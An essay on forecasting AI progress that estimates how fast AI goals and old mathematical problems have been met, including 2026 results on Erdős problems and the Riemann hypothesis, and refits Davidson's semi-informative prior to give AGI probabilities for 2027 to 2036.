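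A fairer comparison uses only goals expected to take about ten years. Simon had three such goals, and none was met on time. Ten of the 20 from 2016 were met. This suggests that forecasters have become more realistic, progress has sped up, or both, but we can't tell which from the lists alone.

### Old mathematical problems settled in 2026

The best evidence for a real speed-up comes from mathematics, where problems are usually worded clearly and others can check the solutions.

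In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. With better grids, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. These arrangements disproved Erdős's conjecture after 80 years. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

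In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon, who works in the field, writes that everyone in it had thought about the problem and that many excellent researchers had tried and failed to solve it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, suspects that most of them were trying to prove the conjecture. Few people would have done all four things needed to find the counterexample: work on the problem seriously, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worth exploring more complicated number systems than the one behind Erdős's grids, and know the right part of number theory.

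Timothy Gowers, another contributor, was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea. But he bet that AI would soon solve problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

Later results support his bet. In October, OpenAI released a proof in the theory of prime numbers that certain numbers, called Landau-Siegel zeros, do not exist. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had tried to prove this for decades, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

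On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had checked the proof with several independent programs and used two tools to confirm that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis.

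The proof also affects a goal on Reddy's 1988 list, for a computer to make a major mathematical discovery. In October 2026 it was unclear whether anyone had met it. Most judges would now say the goal was met after 38 years, though a strict judge might ask how much of the work Alpöge did.

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much relies on existing techniques. This doesn't affect measured waiting times, because the problem counts as settled either way, but it does matter for forecasting. If existing techniques were enough, AI may be working through a stock of problems that people could have solved, and that stock will eventually run out.

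The change was quick. In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved none of the problems in the two hardest categories of a test of open problems by the research group Epoch AI. It also described the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, as equally out of reach for AI and for people.

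### How many problems did AI fail to solve?

Famous successes are a poor basis for estimating a rate because people hear about them only when they happen. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", following a point the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture.

One way round this is to use a list of problems published before the solutions. On 16 April 2026 Bloom posted his ten top Erdős problems, including the unit distance problem, and OpenAI announced its result on that problem 34 days later. At AI Impacts' historical rate for conjectures, 0.59 percent a year, the chance of any of ten problems being settled within 34 days is about 0.5 percent. This is good evidence of a higher rate, though people might not be discussing Bloom's list if none of its problems had been settled.

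Some developers have also reported how many problems their systems tried. Google DeepMind ran one system on 353 Erdős problems and solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report. The same system proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of earlier attempts. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* reports that OpenAI's October papers came from giving a model 4,000 problems.

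| Attempt | Problems tried | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on Erdős problems in an early 2026 database | various | | 1–2% |
| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Google DeepMind, number sequences | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | 4,000 | 722 papers | about 18% |

The shares don't show a trend, because the problems differ in difficulty. Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, and each AI system could spend up to $300 per problem. Four other systems solved none. Running later systems on the same problems with the same budget would show whether AI is improving.

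Still, the shares are high compared with the historical rate of 0.59 percent a year. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about 24 of 4,000 conjectures in a year. If each of OpenAI's papers settles one problem, its model settled about thirty times as many. Even the 3 percent on the hard list equals about five years of progress at the historical rate.

These comparisons exaggerate the speed-up for three reasons. AI Impacts studied conjectures notable enough for Wikipedia, and most of the 4,000 are probably more obscure. OpenAI's papers had not been peer-reviewed when it released them. An AI system also quickly solves the problems it can and then makes little progress until someone builds a better one, so a good result over a few days can't be extrapolated to a yearly rate.

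Some of the solutions are not new, either. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding existing proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two enthusiasts who thought on Christmas Day 2025 that AI had solved Problem 333, until someone found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. A historian who used the date on the website would overstate the wait by almost fifty years and wrongly count a success in the 2020s. The correct date is that of the earliest valid solution.

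People also disagree about which solutions to count. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts dozens of open problems solved in a few months, while Hindustan Times counts hundreds since September. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports 2,616 on one website. Many of these came from the encyclopedia of number sequences, and the site has separate categories for results already known and for problems stated incorrectly.

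### When nobody was trying

A problem's age can also overstate how long people worked on it. Tao warned, according to The Decoder, that if a problem was open for 50 years before AI solved it, the most likely reason is that nobody had seriously tried. Most of those years would then be idle, in the sense used for dropped goals. Counting them as exposure makes the old rate look lower than it was and the speed-up look larger.

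This objection applies to many obscure problems but not to the unit distance conjecture, the Landau-Siegel zeros or the Riemann hypothesis, which good mathematicians worked on for decades.

Problems that a few people worked on fall in between. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first part of the Yang-Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. He thinks the second part, for which nobody has laid similar groundwork, is "pretty far off".

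If Witten is right, AI got this problem solved sooner by putting in work that people had not. That still raises the rate at which goals are met, because the problem was open and few people were likely to finish it. But this case doesn't show whether AI can also solve problems for which nobody has done the groundwork.

### Letting the rate change over time

The constant-rate estimate divides all the successes by all the exposure. An estimate that lets the rate vary splits history into periods and divides the successes in each period by the exposure in that period. A goal contributes exposure to every period in which it was open, no matter when it was posed. For example, chess contributes 32 years before 1990 and seven after, and its success counts in the later period.

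| Period | Exposure (years) | Goals met | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1990 | 101 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1990–2010 | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 2010–2026 | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |

Grouping by period tests for a speedup more directly than grouping goals by when they were posed, which counts chess and Go with the older goals even though both were met after 1990. Quick successes among young goals can't explain the rise in the rate at which goals are met, because young goals account for a smaller share of the exposure after 2010 than before 1990.

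The rate at which goals are met appears to have quadrupled, but this estimate is based on only six successes. Using a separate rate for each of the three periods makes the record 2.8 times as probable as using a single rate, but an improvement at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time even if the rate had never changed. The estimate also depends on where the periods are divided, since starting the last one in 2015 instead of 2010 raises its rate from 4.4 to 6.8 percent.

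With a rate for each period, the chance that a goal is still open is

S = e^(−(*r*₁*t*₁ + *r*₂*t*₂ + …))

where *r*₁ is the rate in the first period, *t*₁ is the number of years the goal was open during it, and so on. For the goal of common sense, which McCarthy posed in 1959, the sum is 0.010 × 31 + 0.029 × 20 + 0.044 × 16, or about 1.6. The chance that it would still be open in 2026 is e^(−1.6), about 20 percent. If the rate had been 4.4 percent all along, the chance would have been 5 percent.

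### Why old open goals then show less

Thring's goal of a household robot has gone unmet for 62 years. If goals like it are met at a constant rate, a wait this long is about 140 times as likely at a rate of 2 percent a year as at 10 percent.

Now suppose that the rate was 0.5 percent until 2016 and has since been either 10 percent or 2 percent. The chance that the goal is still open is 28 percent in the first case and 63 percent in the second, so the wait favours the lower rate by only about 2 to 1. A goal posed in 2016 would give the same odds, because the chance that the original goal stayed open for the previous 52 years is the same whichever rate came afterwards.

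The wait can also be converted into years at today's pace. If the rate is now 10 percent and used to be 0.5 percent, each early year counts for a twentieth of a recent one. The 52 early years then equal 2.6 recent ones, and the whole 62-year wait equals 12.6. The weights could come from the rates themselves or from something that might explain them, such as growth in research effort.

Choosing the weights by assuming the speed-up being tested would be a mistake. A forecaster who believes that progress has become twenty times faster can dismiss almost any old failure, and the record will then seem to support that belief. The speed-up has to be estimated from goals with known outcomes, such as the lists and the mathematical problems, before it is used to discount goals that are still open.

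Recent failures are stronger evidence of difficulty than older ones if AI is now meeting goals faster. If AI systems are now much better at mathematics, a problem that stays open after a well-funded attempt in 2026 is probably hard, even if someone posed it only last year. The 66 problems in FrontierMath Erdős that no system solved are better evidence of what AI cannot yet do than an obscure conjecture from 1930 that nobody has tried to solve.

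The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of goal. Robot football and the household robot stayed open while AI systems learned to win olympiad medals and prove theorems. Together these two goals have had 49 years of exposure since 1997 without a success. Mathematicians can check a proof by computer within days, and an AI system can make thousands of attempts at little cost, whereas a robot has to practise in a real or simulated world. A rate estimated from mathematical problems should therefore not be applied to robots. A separate rate for each kind of goal in each period would be ideal, but six successes are too few to estimate even the three rates in the table with any confidence.

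## Turning the estimates into a prior for AGI

Even a rough record of past goals can give a forecaster a prior for AGI, which is the probability they assign before looking at specific evidence about present AI systems. In 2021, Davidson set out a detailed method for choosing this prior. He imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began and gets one update a year on how many researchers and how much computation the field is using, and whether anyone has built AGI. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI by a particular year.

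### Davidson's rule

The method starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how often it has risen before. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely at the outset. If *N* trials have all failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success.

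By the end of 2020, researchers had worked on AI for 64 years without building AGI. After 64 years without success, the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Those figures look sensible, but the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in 1957 and a 91 percent chance within the first ten years. It doesn't account for the common knowledge that very ambitious projects rarely succeed within a decade.

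Davidson makes room for that knowledge by replacing the 2 with a number *m*:

chance of success next year = 1/(*N* + *m*)

In the first year *N* is zero, so the chance is 1/*m*, which he calls the first-trial probability. If *m* is 100, the yearly chance starts at 1/100 and falls to 1/164 after 64 failures, which gives a 9 percent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Raising *m* has the same effect as adding years of failure, so an *m* of 300 gives the same first-year chance as Laplace's rule gives after 298 years of failure.

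To choose *m*, he compared AGI with four reference classes. The table gives the chances of AGI that he drew from each in 2021, before allowing for growth in the field.

| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | at least 1% | at least 7% | most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | at most 9% | at most 33% | some |
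| Other exciting technologies now in development | at most 9% | at most 33% | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | least |

The second class sets an upper limit because such changes are rare. He counts only two in the past 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The third guards against giving every ambitious project good odds, which would predict far more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, or about 1/300 if he had to pick one number.

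### Where 1/300 comes from

The class with the most weight is also the one with survivorship bias. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement that explains the reasoning behind this class, says that data on how often research fields reach ambitious goals would have been ideal. It instead lists successes, such as the atom bomb (15 years from physicists knowing nothing of the strong nuclear force to the bomb) and steam engines (148 years from the first commercial engine to 80 percent of American power). The successes took 78 years on average, which suggested a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

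Many entries on this list are not goals in the sense used here. For example, nobody in 1712 was trying to supply most of America's power with steam, and the people who built the first general-purpose computer in 1945 weren't aiming for three billion internet users. Counting until a technology is in wide use makes the waits longer, while leaving out failures makes them shorter.

He acknowledges that he chose the examples because they succeeded and left out many failed efforts. He gives two reasons why the resulting bias is limited. A year counts as a trial only if a serious field worked on AGI throughout it, and a hopeless field would not have lasted long. Experts also consider AGI feasible, which makes it more like the successful examples. He still cuts the first-trial probability by a factor of 3 to account for the missing failures, and his conservative estimate is 1/300. This implies a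 25 percent chance of success within a century of effort, which he says "feels roughly right".

### Do his two reasons hold up?

Of the four unmet goals in the ten-goal table, sponsors abandoned only the Fifth Generation project. Researchers are still working on the other three after 20 years or more, so sustained effort does little to distinguish met goals from unmet ones.

A research field can also last for reasons unrelated to its largest goal. AI research produced dictation, translation and many other useful programs, which would have kept the field going whether or not AGI was getting closer.

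The argument from sustained effort also relies on hindsight. In a note to the full report for Coefficient Giving, he accepts that AI might have looked like a short-lived fad in 1956. He therefore asks what someone should have believed in 1956 if they had known that AI would remain a serious field with AGI as a central aim. That is a fair question for a forecaster today, who does know this, but AGI should then be compared with other goals that people pursued for decades, including those they still haven't reached.

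Expert opinion is a little more useful. Experts can rule out goals that conflict with known physics, and the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible in some form. But experts also thought that the unmet goals in the table were feasible, and most still do. They were also not good at telling quick goals from slow ones, as their expectations for chess and the olympiad showed. A belief that AGI is feasible lowers the chance that nobody will ever build it, but it is little help in estimating whether the wait is 30 years or 300.

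### Fitting the rule to the ten goals

The record of AI goals allows a forecaster to estimate *m* instead of choosing it. The chance that a goal is still open after *t* years is the product of the chances of failure in each year:

(*m* − 1)/*m* × *m*/(*m* + 1) × (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) × …

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Writing *b* for *m* − 1, what remains is

S(*t*) = *b*/(*b* + *t*).

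Half of the goals are met after *b* years, so *b* is the median wait.

The same curve can be derived without any trials. Suppose that each goal has its own constant rate, and that the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/*b*, so that low rates are common and high ones rare. Averaging e^(−*rt*) over all the rates *r* gives *b*/(*b* + *t*) again. Here *b* describes how difficulty varies among AI goals, and the prior treats AGI as one more goal from the same population. This derivation avoids a problem raised by a commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum post explaining the framework. The commenter calls the framework useless, partly because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability. A better objection, discussed below, is that AGI may not belong to the same population as the other goals.

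A goal met after *t* years contributes *b*/(*b* + *t*)² to the likelihood, which is the steepness of the curve at that point. An unmet goal contributes *b*/(*b* + *t*). For the six met goals and four unmet ones, the product is

*b*^10 / [(*b*+2)² (*b*+5)² (*b*+6)² (*b*+8)² (*b*+39)² (*b*+51)² × (*b*+10)(*b*+20)(*b*+29)(*b*+67)]

This is largest when *b* is about 24. With only the six met goals, the best value is about 10. Leaving out the unmet goals therefore makes the first-trial probability about two and a half times too high, which is close to the factor of 3 that Davidson chose by judgement. The agreement is partly luck, because the ten goals were picked to cover every kind of outcome, and another list would have a different share of failures.

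A second check is to fit the curve to the ten successes on his list that have dates in the supplement. This gives *b* of about 66 and a first-trial probability of about 1/67, which is inside his range. Adding about 14 failures, each open for a century, would cut this probability by a factor of 3. A forecaster who thinks research fields fail more often than this at aims as large as electrification or flight should cut it further.

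At the 95 percent level, the ten goals are compatible with any value of *b* from about 8 to 80. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is far outside that range. The ten waits are about 1,600 times as probable at the best-fitting value as at 1/300. A value of 1/300 could still be right for AGI, because the ten goals are much narrower than AGI, but someone who chooses it is claiming that AGI is harder than nearly all of them.

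### What seventy years without AGI does to the prior

From the end of 1956 to the end of 2026 is 70 years. If nobody has built AGI by then, the chance that someone does so in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is

1 − S(80)/S(70) = 10/(*b* + 80).

The next table uses *b* = 10 for the met goals and *b* = 25 for all ten, since the data don't justify more precision.

| First-trial probability | Basis | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in 2027–2036 | Chance in 2027–2100 |
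|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | six met goals | 50% | 11.1% | 48% |
| 1/26 | all ten goals | 29% | 9.5% | 44% |
| 1/100 | top of Davidson's range | 9% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | his preferred value | 3% | 2.6% | 17% |

In 1956, correcting for unmet goals would have cut the chance of AGI within ten years from 50 to 29 percent. For the ten years after 2026, it only cuts the chance from 11.1 to 9.5 percent. The correction matters less now because the rule adds *m* to the number of failed years, and the 70 actual failures since 1956 outnumber *m* with or without the correction. The correction would have lowered the yearly chance from 1/11 to 1/26 in 1956, but now lowers it only from 1/81 to 1/96.

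The long wait for AGI lowers an optimist's estimate in much the same way as including the missing goals would have. Someone who started at 1/11 gave AGI an 87.5 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so its absence is strong evidence against the easy versions of AGI that made the person so confident. Someone who started at 1/300 gave it only a 19 percent chance, so its absence changes their estimate little.

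This works only because the rule treats the rate as unknown. If a forecaster treated the constant rate from the ten-goal table as known for AGI, no amount of failure would change it. The chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 would then be 42 percent at the met-only rate of 5.4 percent a year and 22 percent at the corrected rate of 2.5 percent, so survivorship bias would still nearly double the forecast.

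The wait also makes the result less sensitive to which goals are on the list.

| Goals used | Best-fitting *b* | Chance in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 24 | 9.6% |
| Without the dropped Fifth Generation project | 22 | 9.8% |
| Without the three robot goals | 23 | 9.7% |
| With three quick benchmarks added | 11.5 | 10.9% |
| With three long-open goals added | 41 | 8.3% |

Adding the quick benchmarks moved the median of the survival curve to 8 years, and adding the long-open goals moved it to 51. Here the same changes leave the chance between 8 and 11 percent. Even under the most optimistic version of the rule, with *b* near zero, the chance cannot exceed 12.5 percent.

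AGI might also be a goal that nobody ever meets. Davidson gives this an initial weight of 10 percent in his central estimate. The weight grows with each year of failure, and it grows fastest for those who expected early success. With *m* = 26, it rises from 10 to 30 percent by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 falls from 9.5 to 6.7 percent. With *m* = 11, the weight rises to 47 percent and the chance falls to 5.9 percent. The more optimistic starting estimate therefore ends up giving a lower chance than the moderate one, as the full report from Coefficient Giving also notes. With *m* = 300, the chance falls only from 2.6 to 2.3 percent.

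### Whether AGI resembles these goals

Davidson's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so it doesn't require a robot that can head a football. Two of the four unmet goals need a robot body, and a critic could reasonably want to exclude them. The same rule would also exclude the desert drive, which succeeded quickly. Excluding all three barely changes *b*, as the table shows. Excluding only the two unmet goals would lower *b* to 16, but that would apply the rule only to failures.

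A more serious problem is that AGI is much broader than any of the ten goals. A system counts as AGI only if it can do virtually every cognitive task, so it has to meet the slowest cognitive goals as well as the quick ones. Suppose that AGI needs several independent achievements, each with *b* = 25 and all worked on from 1956. If the set is still incomplete at the end of 2026, the chance of completing it in 2027 to 2036 is 7.0 percent for three achievements and 2.0 percent for ten. So a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about the same result as ten independent goals of ordinary difficulty.

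Treating the milestones as independent is too pessimistic, though, because one advance in language models met several of them at once. Davidson also tested a model in which researchers complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after a few decades its yearly chance was within a factor of 2 of the one from his simpler rule. He assumed that nobody knows how many steps remain, whereas a forecaster who claims to know is using the inside view.

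### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Research fields typically grow by about 4 percent a year, so Davidson counts each 4 percent of growth in the number of AI researchers as one trial. According to his preferred source, the number grew by 11 percent a year, or almost three trials. This raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

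He also tried treating each 20 percent increase in computation as a trial, because an OpenAI study of image classification suggested that 1 percent more researchers helps about as much as 5 percent more computation. This raised the estimate to 15 percent. Combining the approaches, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

The increase depends on the field having sped up. With *m* = 26, if there was one trial a year until 2026 and there are 2.75 a year afterwards, the chance for 2027 to 2036 is 22 percent. If there had been 2.75 trials a year since 1956, it would be 11 percent, hardly more than in the simple version, because there would also have been more failures in the past.

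Mixing units is also a risk. The value of 26 comes from waits measured in calendar years, during which effort on chess, Go and the other goals was also growing. Someone who counts AGI's trials in researchers would need to measure the ten waits in researchers too and fit *b* again. No good record of the effort on each goal exists, so the calendar version is easier to defend for now. The 22 percent is a rough estimate of how much a real acceleration could add.

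The estimate also depends on when counting starts. If serious attempts became possible only around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, there have been 26 failures instead of 70. The chance for the next ten years is then 16 percent with *m* = 26 and 3.0 percent with *m* = 300. A forecaster who starts in 2000 because progress has been fast since then has already used the direct evidence and should not use it again later.

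### What the reviewers said

Davidson published three academic reviews of his report, along with his replies. In one of them, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which make every assumption clear in the introduction, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout. The criticism is fair here because the downward adjustment for missing failures, which changes the answer more than most of the mathematics does, is in a supplement.

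Another reviewer called the report the most serious attempt he had seen at estimating AGI's arrival, but would not have bet on its conclusions. He objected to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability. A coin that thorough testing has shown to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50 percent chance of heads, though a gambler should treat them differently. He wanted a set of weighted probabilities and a way of making decisions that accounts for the lack of confidence.

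The reply was that one combined probability is enough for anyone who maximises expected value, and that it made sense to start with the simplest version. That is reasonable for a first report, but the ten-goal fit supports the reviewer, because it is compatible with values of *b* from 8 to 80. The table's range of about 3 to 11 percent for 2027 to 2036 is more informative than any single figure in it.

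The same reviewer doubted that a fixed chance per trial could represent a project that advances through breakthroughs, since each breakthrough would change the chances. The sequential model partly addresses this objection, but it covers only projects whose remaining steps are unknown.

### If AGI has already arrived

The evidence suggests that AGI, as defined here, had not been achieved by late 2026, when the best systems were still far behind people on questions about pictures and video clips. If it has been achieved, as some people say, the AGI entry becomes a success after 70 years or less, and there is nothing left to forecast.

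A judge who isn't sure whether AGI already exists can treat it like any other disputed goal. A judge who gives that a 5 percent chance, and uses *m* = 26 for the other 95 percent, would put the chance that AGI exists by the end of 2036 at 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.095, or about 14 percent. Under a looser definition, such as reasoning about written questions as well as an ordinary adult, the goal might already be met, and the prior would then have to cover only the stricter goal.

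### How much the prior matters in 2026

In 2021 Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high because his method ignored how far the AI systems of the time were from AGI. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2028, his estimate for 2036 roughly halved. The direct evidence in 2026 instead supports raising near-term estimates, since a single kind of system can now write software, answer questions on almost any subject and settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

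A forecaster can combine a prior with such evidence by multiplying the prior odds by how many times as likely the evidence is if AGI arrives in the period as if it doesn't. The prior of 9.5 percent for 2027 to 2036 is equivalent to odds of about 0.105 to 1. If today's evidence is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 1.05 to 1, a probability of 51 percent. The same evidence would raise a prior of 2.6 percent to 21 percent.

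Published forecasts indicate how strong people think the evidence is. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the institute's expert panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, which implies an overall chance of about 40 percent by then. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, since AI has to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

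The table shows how many times each forecast multiplies the odds from the prior.

| Forecast | Chance | Prior with *m* = 26 | Multiplies odds by | Prior with *m* = 300 | Multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, by October 2032 | 50% | 6% | 16 | 1.5% | 64 |
| Expert panel, by 2050 | about 40% | 20% | 2.6 | 6% | 10 |

Starting from the ten goals, it takes only modest evidence to reach the expert panel's forecast but much stronger evidence to reach the Metaculus forecast. For the latter, the achievements of 2026 would have to be 16 times as likely if AGI is due by 2032 as if it is further away. If AGI is due by 2032, they are about what one would expect, say with a probability of 60 percent, so they would have had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by now if it were further away. This is hard to accept because some of the field's pioneers thought as highly of a winning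 chess program, and AGI still does not exist decades after Deep Blue.

But Deep Blue could only play chess. Present systems do many different things, so they are better evidence than any earlier success, and a factor between 3 and 10 seems easier to defend than 1 or 64. With *m* = 26, this range gives a 24 to 51 percent chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036, and with *m* = 300, a 7 to 21 percent chance. These factors are judgements, whereas *b* was fitted to data.

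The prior still deserves some weight, because the choice between 1/26 and 1/300 changes the odds by a factor of almost 4, however strong the evidence is. Correcting for unmet goals changes them by a factor of only 1.2. So in 2026 a forecaster should worry most about the strength of the direct evidence, then about how much harder AGI is than a typical AI goal, and last about whether the list of typical goals included unmet ones.

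Using both a fitted prior and the direct evidence also risks counting some successes twice. Three of the six met goals (Go, the Winograd schemas and the olympiad) were met by the kind of system whose abilities make up the direct evidence. One remedy is to fit the prior only to the record up to the end of 2010, when three goals had been met, five were open and two had not yet been posed. The best-fitting *b* is then about 38, and the chance of AGI in 2027 to 2036, before considering any evidence about present systems, is 8.4 percent.
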